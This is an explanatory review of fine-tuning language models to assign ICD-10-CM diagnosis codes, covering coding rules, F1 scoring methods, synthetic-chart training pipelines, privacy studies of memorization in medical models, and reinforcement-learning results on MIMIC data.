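# Automated ICD-10-CM Coding by Fine-Tuned Language Models: Accuracy Across Clinical Domains and the Limits of Testing on Synthetic Charts

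## Diagnosis codes, coders and how a coding model is scored

Automated medical coding uses software to read clinicians' notes about a patient and pick the codes that go on the bill. In the United States, the diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, a list of more than 70,000 entries that hospitals, insurers and health statisticians share. Trained specialists called clinical coders have long done this work. Researchers and companies now also train language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it) to read a chart, meaning the note or notes for one visit or hospital stay, and write out its codes.

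Because real charts are private, some developers train and test their models on synthetic charts, which are notes that a language model has written about invented patients. People in the field disagree about whether a good score on synthetic charts carries over to real ones. Much of the disagreement depends on what makes a code correct, what a coder does with a chart, and what a score such as "F1 0.81" measures.

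### What a code contains

According to the CDC, the US public health agency, its National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) adapted ICD-10-CM from ICD-10 with permission from the World Health Organization, which owns the original. ICD-10 is used to code causes of death on death certificates, while the US version, ICD-10-CM (Clinical Modification), covers illness in living patients.

Every code starts with a letter and has three to seven characters, with a decimal point after the third if there are more than three. For example, G56.01 is the code for carpal tunnel syndrome on the right side, in which pressure on a nerve at the wrist makes the hand numb and weak. The G puts it in the chapter on diseases of the nervous system, which runs from G00 to G99. The first three characters, G56, give the category, disorders of a single nerve in the arm. The 0 after the decimal point narrows that to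 carpal tunnel syndrome. (Damage to the ulnar nerve, which runs past the elbow, has a 2 in that place.) The final character gives the side.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G56 | Disorders of a single nerve in the arm (category) |
| G56.0 | Carpal tunnel syndrome (subcategory) |
| G56.00 | Carpal tunnel syndrome, side unspecified |
| G56.01 | Carpal tunnel syndrome, right |
| G56.02 | Carpal tunnel syndrome, left |
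| G56.03 | Carpal tunnel syndrome, both sides |

Only the last four entries can go on a claim, the bill that a hospital or clinic sends to an insurer. Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the federal rules for the list, a code shorter than its full length is invalid. (CMS is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the big public insurance programs.) Full length varies by code. I10, ordinary high blood pressure, has no subdivisions, so it is complete at three characters.

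Some codes need all seven characters. According to an undated fact sheet from the coding-reference company Find-A-Code, the seventh character in the injury chapters marks the stage of care, which can be an initial encounter, a later one, or the treatment of a late effect. It must always be in seventh place, so shorter codes are padded with the letter X, as in W19.XXXA, an unspecified fall at the initial encounter. The fact sheet also says the second character is always a digit, which is no longer true. The chapter on congenital and genetic disorders now runs from Q00 to QA1, so a program that checks codes against the old pattern would reject valid ones.

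The longer format has room for the cause, site and severity of a disease (American Medical Association, 2014) and for the side of the body. It also makes the list much longer. ICD-9-CM, which ICD-10-CM replaced in 2015, had about 14,000 codes, while the current edition has 74,879 (Unbound Medicine, *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*). The list changes every year. The edition that took effect on October 1, 2026 added 190 codes, deleted 30 and revised four (ACDIS, *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*).

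### From chart to claim

A coder reads the whole record, notes the conditions that the clinicians diagnosed or treated, and looks up each one in two places. The Alphabetic Index lists medical terms with a code beside each, and the Tabular List lists the codes by chapter, with notes. For the wrist patient, the coder looks under "Syndrome, carpal tunnel" in the Index and finds G56.0-, where the dash means that characters are missing. The coder then finds those characters in the Tabular List. CMS and NCHS require both lookups because the Index doesn't always give the full code, and the side of the body can only come from the Tabular List.

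Notes in the Tabular List govern which codes can appear together. In one official example, code F45.8, which covers physical complaints with psychological causes, includes teeth grinding, and a note under it excludes G47.63, teeth grinding during sleep. A patient who grinds their teeth therefore gets only one of the two codes. But F45.8 also includes menstrual pain of psychological origin, and a patient who has that and grinds their teeth at night gets both codes because the conditions are unrelated. Other notes set the order of the codes. For example, dementia in Parkinson's disease takes two codes, with Parkinson's disease first.

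The ICD-10-CM guidelines for the fiscal year from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027 are 121 pages long, and the federal health-information law HIPAA makes them binding. CMS told its contractors that the date of service normally determines whether the new codes apply. A chart from September 2026 and an otherwise identical one from October can therefore need different codes.

Several of the rules would surprise anyone who thought of coding as matching words to a list:

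- The coder doesn't second-guess the diagnosis. If the physician states that the patient has a condition, that statement is enough, and the coder does not check it against clinical criteria.
- Symptoms that routinely come with a disease get no code of their own, unless the classification has an instruction to the contrary. If nobody has reached a diagnosis by the end of the visit, the symptoms are what the coder reports.
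- Where the Index links two conditions by the word "with", the coder assumes that one caused the other, even if the physician never wrote so. A chart that mentions diabetes in one place and chronic kidney disease in another gets a code for diabetic kidney disease, unless the physician ruled the link out.
- "Unspecified" codes are legitimate when the record really lacks the detail. Choosing a more specific code without support in the record is an error.

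The rules for coding which side of the body is affected show how much of a patient's history a coder needs. Suppose a patient has carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists and a surgeon operates on the right one first. The claim for that operation carries G56.03 (both sides), since both wrists were still affected. The claim for the second operation carries G56.02 (left only) if the first one worked, and G56.03 again if it didn't fully work. A note on the second operation that reads "left carpal tunnel release" could fit either case. If the physician left the side out, the coder may take it from a nurse's or another clinician's entry. If the entries conflict, the coder has to ask the physician, which is called a query, and a model that only turns one note into one list of codes has no such step.

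Finally, the coder lists the code for the main reason for care first, followed by codes for the other conditions as secondary diagnoses, some of which raise the payment. The list then goes on the claim.

### Writing codes out, or scoring a fixed list

The older way to automate coding is with a classifier, which computes a score for every code on a fixed list based on the chart and assigns each code whose score clears a threshold. A classifier can't invent a code, but it also can't assign a real code that is missing from its list. Lowering the threshold makes it assign more codes, both correct and incorrect.

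A language model reads the chart and writes codes as text, a few characters at a time, rather than choosing them from a fixed list. It can therefore write something that looks like a code but isn't one.

Off-the-shelf language models are bad at assigning diagnosis codes. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each training example pairs an instruction and a hospital discharge summary with the right answer, a list of the codes for that stay between two markers. Training adjusts the model to make each successive piece of that answer more likely. After enough examples, the model has learned the answer format and which codes turn up often.

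This training rewards the model for predicting the right next piece of text, but people judge it on the finished set of codes. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers for the same chart. A program scores each answer against the right codes, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

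They ran their tests on MIMIC, a family of public research datasets of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Coding models are usually tested on these datasets, which researchers need credentials and a signed data agreement to use. MIMIC-III comes with the older ICD-9-CM codes and MIMIC-IV with ICD-10-CM codes. Models are scored against the codes the hospital recorded, even where those codes are wrong.

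Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on assigning both diagnosis and procedure codes in MIMIC-IV. With prompting alone, it reached an F1 (a score from 0 to 1, explained below) of at most 0.03. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.52, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.59. PLM-ICD, an older and simpler kind of system and the best classifier in the comparison, scored 0.60. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and the language model ended up roughly level with PLM-ICD. Both language models in the study were small, and larger ones may do better.

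Wang and colleagues drop invalid codes from a model's answer before scoring it. An invented code therefore doesn't lower the model's precision, though the model still loses credit for the real code it should have written. In a billing office, someone would have to catch and correct the invented code.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a model, a tester compares the codes it assigns to each chart with reference codes, the codes that count as correct for that chart. Many papers call these the gold standard.

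Precision = right codes assigned ÷ all codes assigned

Recall = right codes assigned ÷ all reference codes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55.

Suppose Chart A has five reference codes. The model assigns eight codes, and four are right. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.50, its recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.62. Chart B has two reference codes and the model assigns exactly those, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00.

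| | Reference codes | Codes assigned | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart A | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Chart B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both, pooled | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The model's F1 over both charts can be computed in three ways. The per-chart average is the mean of the two charts' F1 scores, 0.81, and gives every chart the same weight. The micro average pools all the code decisions and computes a single F1 from the totals, so charts with many codes weigh more. The model assigned ten codes, six of them right, and seven were wanted, which gives a micro average of 0.71. The third way is to average the precisions (0.75) and the recalls (0.90) over the two charts and take the F1 of those averages, which gives 0.82.

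These averaging methods are all valid, but they can give the same model different scores, such as 0.81 and 0.71. A test set with many short, easy charts will also raise the per-chart average. A score is therefore close to useless for comparison unless its averaging method is reported.

F1 also doesn't distinguish between extra codes and missed codes. Suppose Chart A were reversed, with eight reference codes and five codes assigned by the model, four of them correct. Precision would be 0.80 and recall 0.50, but F1 would still be 0.62. The effect on the claim would be quite different. In the original Chart A, the model put four conditions on the patient's bill that the reference doesn't support. In the reversed version, it would add only one unsupported code but leave out four supported ones. Assessing whether a model is safe to use therefore requires separate precision and recall figures.

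### Common codes and rare ones

The macro average is calculated by computing F1 for each code across all charts and then averaging over the codes, so every code has the same weight, however rarely it occurs.

Suppose a test set has 100 charts with I10, high blood pressure, and two with E70.0, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria. The model assigns I10 to 90 of the right charts and 10 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.90 on that code. It never assigns E70.0, so its F1 on that code is 0. The macro F1, the average of the two scores, is 0.45. The micro F1, which pools the counts for both codes, is 0.89, only about 0.01 lower than the score for I10 alone.

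If the model finds one of the two phenylketonuria charts, micro F1 rises from 0.89 to 0.90 and macro F1 rises from 0.45 to 0.78. So micro F1 can be high even when the model fails completely on rare codes, and a few charts can change macro F1 a lot. Macro F1 is sometimes defined instead as the F1 of the averaged precision and averaged recall, which gives 0.81 in this example. Wang and colleagues average the F1 scores of the individual codes.

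Real results have the same pattern. On MIMIC-IV, Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model had a micro F1 of 0.59 and a macro F1 of 0.21 after reinforcement learning. Their "full" code set was easier than its name suggests because it left out codes with fewer than ten training examples. On a version with only the 50 most frequent codes, which many papers also use, the same kind of model, trained the same way, reached 0.74 micro and 0.70 macro. The choice of code list moved the micro score by 15 points, far more than the gap between the best language model and the best classifier in either version.

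### Exact match, category match and top-1 accuracy

All of the above assumes exact match, where a prediction counts only if every character is right. Suppose the reference codes for a chart are G56.01 (carpal tunnel syndrome, right) and I10, and the model assigns G56.02 and I10. Only I10 matches, so the F1 is 0.50. The one wrong digit counts as two errors, because G56.02 is a wrong code assigned and G56.01 is a reference code missed.

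Category match compares only the first three characters, so both wrist codes become G56 and the model's F1 rises to 1.00. This can be a fair test of whether a model has roughly identified the patient's condition, which might be enough for some health statistics. It is a poor guide to billing, since a claim needs the full code, including the correct side. Category match would also count G56.21, damage to the ulnar nerve on the right, as a match for carpal tunnel syndrome, even though that disorder affects a different nerve.

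Top-1 accuracy is looser in a different way, because it scores only the first code a model lists. The tester decides whether that code must match the chart's main diagnosis or can match any of its reference codes, which is much easier. In Chart A, the model gets full marks on the lenient version if its first code is one of its four correct ones, even though four of its eight codes are unsupported and it missed one reference code. Top-1 accuracy makes some sense for a visit with a single complaint and a single code, but for a hospital stay with a dozen diagnoses it leaves most of the codes unchecked. A top-1 accuracy of 0.90 can't sensibly be compared with an F1 of 0.59, even if both come from the same charts.

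## The case for training and testing on synthetic charts

Developers need thousands of correctly coded charts to build a coding model, and hospitals can't simply hand those over. Supporters of synthetic charts think a language model can write them instead. The strongest case comes from Veradigm, which sells health-record software and data, and the cloud-data company Snowflake. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large open model only on synthetic charts, which raised its exact-match F1 on other synthetic charts from 0.18 to 0.70. They argue that this approach protects patients and that, unlike real records, synthetic charts let developers control what goes into the training set.

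### What a model can give away

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reproduce its training text, sometimes word for word. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured this on a task close to coding in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They then gave the model the opening of each record and had it continue the text. The continuations contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the legal term for details that can identify a patient. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names (counting doctors' names) and 79 were locations.

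The model repeated more of its training data when it was given a longer opening from a record. With 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 2% of its continuations repeated 30 or more tokens in a row from the training data. With 500 tokens, 28% did. The untuned model's figures were 0% and 7%, so some of the overlap is presumably boilerplate that any model could produce. Stopping the training early doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a closely related model, memorization had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

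*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could extract with less than the first page of a patient's record. The researchers further trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices, with the patients' names left in. They then prompted it with details that an appointment reminder would show and billing staff routinely see, namely the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the clinician and the practice. In 96% of attempts, the model reproduced at least one passage from that patient's notes. When a generated note disclosed HIV, bipolar disorder or an abortion, the disclosure was correct at least 98% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers chose the test patients so that about half had each condition. When the prompt contained only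 public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the disclosures were about as accurate as guessing.

This is near the worst case, because Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and tested the raw model, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. About 36% of the repeated text was template wording. Memorized text may be harder to extract from a model that has learned to answer with a list of codes, but the Yale result suggests that training on a narrow task does not guarantee this.

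The usual remedy is to remove identifying details before training. Under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" rule, a hospital can share notes once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and addresses. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with standard software, then trained a small language model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text, including sex, borough and type of insurance. An attacker could search a list of patients for those who match the guesses and pick one at random.

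At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common value. On a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, it would expose roughly 170 people. The scenario gives the attacker a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders would have, but it leaves out social media and web searches, which a determined attacker would use. *DIRI* (2024) reports a much higher rate. Its system, built on language models, picked the right patient from a database of several thousand 9% of the time, even after existing tools had masked every identifier they could find.

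A coding model can also reveal whether a patient's note was in its training set. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to assign the 50 most common ICD-9 codes. They then tested an attack by someone who already has a patient's note. The attack relies on the tendency of models to be more confident on text they trained on, and it flagged training notes at a rate 47 percentage points higher than other notes. Such a leak would matter if, for example, every patient in the training set came from an HIV clinic.

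Researchers carried out all of these attacks, mostly under conditions that favor the attacker. Hospitals also have defenses other than synthetic charts, such as keeping the model in-house or hiding its probabilities from users. The evidence gives a company reason to hesitate before it trains a model on real notes and sells it to thousands of clinics. It is a weaker argument against a hospital training a model on its own notes for its own coders.

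### From a real document to an invented patient

The pipeline does start from real documents, but very little of each one is supposed to survive. For diagnosis codes, the first half works like this, with a made-up example:

1. In a secure environment, the team collects real clinical documents. It reduces each one to an abstract description of its structure and writing style that omits everything specific to the patient. A description might read "short orthopedic follow-up, headings for history, exam and plan, heavy use of abbreviations".
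2. A program picks an ICD-10-CM code at random, called the seed code. Say it is G56.01, carpal tunnel syndrome on the right.
3. The pipeline adds other codes that could plausibly occur in the same patient, such as type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure.
4. A language model writes a note that fits both the description and the codes.

Cook and colleagues label each finished note afresh, because the language model that wrote it may have left out a condition it was supposed to mention, or added one. A program splits the chart into lines and converts each line into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the ICD-10-CM codes whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. For "Right CTS, confirmed on nerve conduction study", those might be G56.01, G56.00 and a few other nerve disorders of the arm. A language model chooses among these candidates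 and records which line supports the choice. The team also reviewed the output to allow for changes in terminology and for valid codes that the first pass had missed.

Labeling a synthetic chart after it is written, as in the Veradigm pipeline, should keep details missing from the note out of the reference codes. The more obvious method is to have a language model rewrite a real chart and keep the real codes, but rewriting loses detail. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, used three small models to rewrite millions of MIMIC notes. Predictions of death in hospital or readmission worked as well on the rewritten notes as on the originals, but micro F1 for ICD coding fell by 4 to 10% because the codes depended on details that had been dropped. In one model's versions of notes longer than 2,000 words, only about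 31% of the original facts survived. Rewriting in short chunks recovered most of the loss but introduced more errors.

Each label in a synthetic chart also comes with the line that supports it. Hospital billing data normally lists codes for the whole stay without showing where each one came from.

The labeling step looks weakest where the coding rules link distant parts of a chart. For example, the rules presume a link between diabetes and chronic kidney disease, so a chart with type 2 diabetes on one line and chronic kidney disease on another should normally be coded E11.22. A search on the diabetes line alone would more naturally return E11.9, diabetes without complications. Cook and colleagues call their data "policy-aware" and list explicit use of the coding guidelines as a strength, but their account of the labeling describes no step that links separate lines. If the language model had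 the whole chart when it chose the codes, it may have caught many of these cases. If it didn't, the reference codes contain the mistake, and the fine-tuned model will learn it.

Procedures needed a different pipeline because physicians bill for them using a separate list, CPT (Current Procedural Terminology), which doesn't have the nested categories of ICD-10-CM. A language model wrote each procedure note from a CPT code in the range for one specialty. Because language models tend to invent CPT codes, the model identified further procedures in the note with short descriptions instead of codes. A program then matched those descriptions against the current CPT catalog, and a language model picked the final codes from the valid matches. The team discarded any note that ended up with no valid code. This keeps the training data clean, but it also removes such notes from the test data, which came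 from the same process. The team recorded how many notes it discarded but doesn't report the number.

### Control over the training set

Besides privacy, synthetic charts can offer better coverage of rare codes. Most codes are rare in real records, some of them too rare for Wang and colleagues to include in their MIMIC test. A generator that starts from a randomly chosen code can produce a chart for phenylketonuria as easily as one for high blood pressure. Liu and colleagues' results give some independent support for this. They found that adding their rewritten notes to the training data helped most on rare codes, even though they hadn't written the notes for coding.

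Synthetic charts can also cover new codes. When the October 2026 edition added 190 codes, no hospital had past charts coded with them, but a developer could have generated some on the first day. Cook and colleagues also generated charts for three groups of codes they considered hard: advanced illness, frailty, and social circumstances such as housing problems. The model's F1 on those groups ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.

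Synthetic charts can still reveal whose records they were based on. Sarkar and colleagues, whom Cook and colleagues cite in support of synthetic text, had GPT-3.5 write synthetic notes from key phrases in real MIMIC notes. A coding classifier trained on the synthetic notes had a micro F1 of 0.66 to 0.68, against 0.69 for the same kind of classifier trained on the real notes. An attacker's advantage in identifying whose notes were used to produce the training set fell only from 37 points to between 32 and 35. Jiang and colleagues say that models fine-tuned on synthetic data should face the same privacy scrutiny as the underlying data.

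That seems too strict for the Veradigm charts. Sarkar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 1,000 phrases from each extraction program for a single patient's note. Cook and colleagues pass on a description of the format and style, and the diagnoses start from a random code, so the invented patient's illnesses shouldn't correspond to any real person's. For a leak to occur, a private detail would have to get into the description, carry over into the invented note and then be memorized by the model. But the main safeguard at the first step is a prompt telling a language model to leave such details out. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that automatic filters would strengthen this safeguard, and they report no attack on the finished model. Running one would have been an easy way to support the central claim.

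### Training the model

Cook and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family, over seventeen times the size of the one Wang and colleagues used. They updated all of its parameters in four passes through the data, using eight high-end Nvidia chips. Each example paired a chart with its labels. For each diagnosis code, the model had to produce a structured record containing the code, a short clinical reason, and the evidence and its location in the chart. For each procedure, it gave the code and a reason. Billing software can easily process this fixed format, and a coder can check the cited line directly.

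After removing near-duplicates, the study used 95% of the charts for training and held back 5% for testing. It doesn't give the size of the training set. The main diagnosis results come from 761 held-out charts, and if those are the whole 5%, the model trained on about 14,500.

No example could be longer than 8,192 tokens, which is perhaps 6,000 words of ordinary English and fewer of clinical shorthand. The record of a long hospital stay can easily exceed that. To make the task harder and imitate visits where a patient has several problems at once, the team also took 30% of the diagnosis training set and joined the notes in pairs, merging their codes and renumbering the lines.

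Training on joined notes teaches a model to keep track of more text and more codes, but a joined note only roughly imitates a complicated patient, whose problems interact. If one note mentions diabetes and the other kidney disease, the merged labels code them as unrelated. It isn't clear how often such pairs came up.

### The scores

| What has to match | Untuned model, F1 | Fine-tuned model, F1 |
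|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis category (first three characters) | – | 0.864 |
| Exact diagnosis code | 0.180 | 0.704 |
| Exact diagnosis code and its place in the chart | – | 0.629 |
| Exact procedure code (CPT) | 0.193 | 0.736 |

The fine-tuned model scored much higher than the untuned one on both code lists. The drop from 0.864 to 0.704 means that the fine-tuned model often found the right family of conditions but picked the wrong code within it. Requiring the correct location as well lowers the score by another 7 or 8 points. The headline figure of 0.704 ignores location, but the study's methods section defines "exact matching" as getting both the code and its evidence right, which gives a score of 0.629.

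These figures are averages over charts, so they can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' micro F1 on MIMIC-IV, which was also measured on real notes rather than invented ones. The study reports only the F1 for the 0.704 result, and gives precision and recall separately only for smaller subsets.

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's other abilities, so the team also ran nine standard tests of medical knowledge before and after. All nine scores fell, most of them slightly, and the average dropped from 82.9% to 79.9%. The biggest loss was on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, where accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.3%. Scores fell by nearly 7 points on the professional medicine test and by less than half a point on the clinical knowledge test.

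Cook and colleagues describe these declines as modest, and they probably are for a tool that only assigns codes. A 7-point loss on exam questions matters more if the model must also explain its codes to a clinician. The abstract's claim that the model "retained its performance" on medical comprehension is too strong.

### What the 0.704 is a comparison with

The study compares the fine-tuned model only with the same Llama model without fine-tuning. The untuned model had no prompt engineering and no code index to search, so it had to generate codes without looking them up, which was already known to work badly. The result shows that fine-tuning on synthetic charts greatly improves the model's coding. It can't show whether fine-tuning is a better use of effort than giving the untuned model a search tool, or whether a 70-billion-parameter language model is more accurate than a simpler classifier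 trained on the same charts. On real notes, Wang and colleagues' model showed a similarly large improvement but only matched an older classifier.

The study doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with the system that produced the reference codes for diagnoses, though the team had already built that system. It searches the code descriptions and has a language model choose among the results. Running it directly on new charts would be the natural alternative to fine-tuning. On this test set it would score close to 1.00, because the reference codes are its own output. In effect, the fine-tuned model's score of 0.704 measures how well it reproduces that output without access to the index of code descriptions. The fine-tuned model could still be worth having if it is cheaper or faster to run, but the study compares neither cost nor speed.

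The training and test charts also came from the same generator. Removing near-duplicates stops the model from scoring well by repeating a chart it has memorized, but the charts still share features such as the phrasing of the model that wrote them and the habits of the system that labeled them. If the labeler always chooses E11.9 when it should choose E11.22, a model that has learned the same error is scored as correct. Cook and colleagues don't say whether they kept charts built from the same real document on the same side of the split, so a test chart could share its layout and style with several training charts. When clinical experts vetted the labels on 100 synthetic charts, the model's F1 against the codes they accepted was only 0.44.

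### Help for coders, on the developers' own account

At current accuracy, Cook and colleagues see the model as an assistant that suggests codes and flags ambiguities, while coders and compliance staff handle exceptions and make the final decision. Without that review, a model with an exact-match F1 of 0.70 on tidy charts would lead to many wrong claims.

They also acknowledge several limits. The source documents were not very diverse, the human review was small, and a fixed computing budget may have lowered the scores. Synthetic notes may lack the noise and quirks of real ones, and performance may need rechecking as the coding rules change. They did not compare the model with a domain-specific baseline, and the study wasn't designed to measure productivity or time per chart. They describe synthetic data as a way to reduce risk and get early evidence, and say it can't replace validation on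 real documentation.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, they write that their results suggest fine-tuned models "can be used appropriately in real-world medical coding workflows". That claim is stronger than the study supports, since the model never coded a real chart in it. The more cautious version, that synthetic charts are an early stage before a test on real records, is much easier to defend. A developer who follows it still needs real charts before the product ships, but only for testing, so far fewer patients' records are at risk of ending up in the model.

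## The case for training on real hospital records

Cook and colleagues accept that a coding model needs testing on real documentation before a hospital relies on it. Other researchers want real charts in the training set as well. A hospital's past charts already include the codes that its coders billed, so nobody has to label them again. Those codes also occur in realistic proportions, whereas the Veradigm pipeline starts each chart from a randomly chosen code. A real hospital codes high blood pressure very often and phenylketonuria almost never, and a model that has learned those frequencies can make a better guess when a note is vague. Testing on real charts also measures how well the model does its intended job, though the codes that hospitals record contain errors.

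In a small early experiment, Nawab, Fernbach and colleagues (*Fine-tuning for accuracy*, 2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 notes for each of the ten most common ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. On 100 other notes per code, the model listed the expected code 62.6% of the time, up from 29.7% before fine-tuning. The researchers checked only for that code, so extra wrong codes did not lower the score.

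### What each stage of training adds

Wang and colleagues used far more charts and scored the complete list of codes. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the full MIMIC-IV code set, which includes procedure codes but not the rarest codes. Precision and recall are micro averages.

| System | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only (best prompt) | 0.242 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
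| After fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.468 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.637 | 0.542 | 0.586 | 0.206 |
| After training with hints | 0.630 | 0.550 | 0.587 | 0.212 |
| PLM-ICD (older classifier) | 0.624 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.237 |

Prompting failed even when the prompt included three similar charts with their codes, partly because the model wrote invalid codes or put codes outside the markers the scoring program uses to find them. Fine-tuning fixes these formatting errors.

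Wang and colleagues computed the training loss only on the list of codes, not on the note that precedes it. The model is therefore not trained to reproduce patients' notes, which should reduce the risk that it memorizes them, though the researchers didn't test for leaks.

The fine-tuned model's lists were too short. For every 100 reference codes it wrote about 80 codes, of which 47 were right. Reinforcement learning goes after this problem by scoring whole lists. Each of the eight lists that the model writes for a chart earns its F1 on that chart as a reward, which simplifies to:

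reward = 2 × right codes ÷ (codes assigned + reference codes)

If a model lists eight codes for a chart with five reference codes and gets four right, it scores 2 × 4 ÷ (8 + 5), or 0.62. An answer with no readable list scores 0.

A reward of 0.62 could be excellent on a difficult chart and poor on an easy one, so the program scores each of the eight lists relative to the others. It subtracts the average reward from each list's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.08, a list with a reward of 0.62 scores +1.5 and one with a reward of 0.42 scores −1. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first list and less likely to write the second. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by changing those probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference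 copy of the model.

After this stage, the model wrote about 85 codes for every 100 reference codes, and 54 of them were correct. Precision and recall both rose. The gain was larger on the older MIMIC-III data, where micro F1 rose from 0.458 to 0.565, though PLM-ICD still scored higher at 0.597. The stage took about 160 hours on four high-end Nvidia chips, compared with 24 hours for fine-tuning.

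The reward has two weaknesses. Every code in a chart counts equally and common codes appear in so many charts that they account for most of the reward, and macro F1 hardly moved. The reward also ignores invalid codes, as the final scoring does, so the model is not directly penalized for inventing them.

Wang and colleagues then tried to recover the codes that the model kept missing. They ran it on the training charts and recorded which reference codes it missed in each. They excluded charts with no missed codes from the next round. For the remaining charts, about half the prompts included one to five of the missed codes, with their descriptions and a statement that they applied to this patient. The researchers favored rare codes and codes that the model often missed. The reward still covered the full list of reference codes, and the test prompts contained none of these hints. After three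 to five rounds, micro F1 had risen by 0.001 and macro F1 by 0.006, a small gain for the extra training.

PLM-ICD's remaining lead is mostly in recall. A classifier scores every code on its list for every chart, while a language model has to generate the code without such a list. Wang and colleagues suggest having a classifier propose candidate codes and a language model check them.

### Giving the codes new names

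A language model that writes codes directly has to spell out strings such as I50.21. In *Beyond ICD Codes*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this a handicap because the strings look nothing like the text the model originally learned from, and related illnesses can have unrelated codes. For example, pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, can cause malignant pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid in the same place. The coding instructions require both codes together, but one is in the chapter on tumors and the other is in the one on respiratory diseases.

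Their system, SemICD, gives each code a new identifier based on its meaning:

1. A program writes a short profile of the code, with its place in the classification, its official description and some synonyms.
2. Another model converts the profile into an embedding.
3. A clustering program uses the embeddings to sort all the codes into up to 128 groups with similar meanings, splits each group into up to 128 smaller ones, and splits those once more. The path through the groups becomes the identifier, with an extra symbol in the few cases where two codes share a path.

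Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) becomes 40-109-0, acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) becomes 40-109-1, and chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) becomes 40-110-0. The clustering grouped the two acute conditions, whereas ICD-10-CM lists the two systolic ones next to each other.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to read a chart and write these identifiers, and to translate profiles into identifiers and back. When it codes a new chart, a program allows only numbers that lead to a real code, so the model can't invent a code. But a wrong number early in the path can commit it to the wrong branch.

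With Qwen3-4B, the new identifiers raised micro F1 on MIMIC-IV from 0.582 to 0.595. Smaller models gained more, and Google's Gemma 3 1B rose from 0.485 to 0.565. To check that the gains came from the identifiers' meaning, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the identifiers among the codes at random. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's score then fell from 0.564 to 0.537, about the same as with ordinary codes.

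The 0.595 is almost equal to PLM-ICD's 0.596, but the two scores come from different tests. Cheng and colleagues kept all 16,155 diagnosis codes, however rare, and left out procedures. Keeping the rare codes is probably the main reason their macro F1 is only 0.122. They didn't run a classifier on the same test, so their result doesn't show whether language models have caught up. Their version with ordinary codes reached 0.582 through fine-tuning alone, against 0.520 for Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the same model. Cheng and colleagues trained for up to six passes instead of three and blocked invalid codes, so more thorough fine-tuning might provide some of the gain from reinforcement learning. The different code lists make it hard to say how much.

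More charts may not raise the score much either. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model trained on 500,000 real episodes of care, about four times the size of the MIMIC-IV set. Its F1 on 50,000 held-out episodes was 0.71. Without the dialysis visits, which are presumably short and repetitive, F1 was 0.579, close to the MIMIC results, and the model got the exact main diagnosis 52% of the time. All but one of the study's authors hold shares in the company developing the model, and coders weren't yet using it in their daily work.

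### A Taiwanese hospital trains its own model

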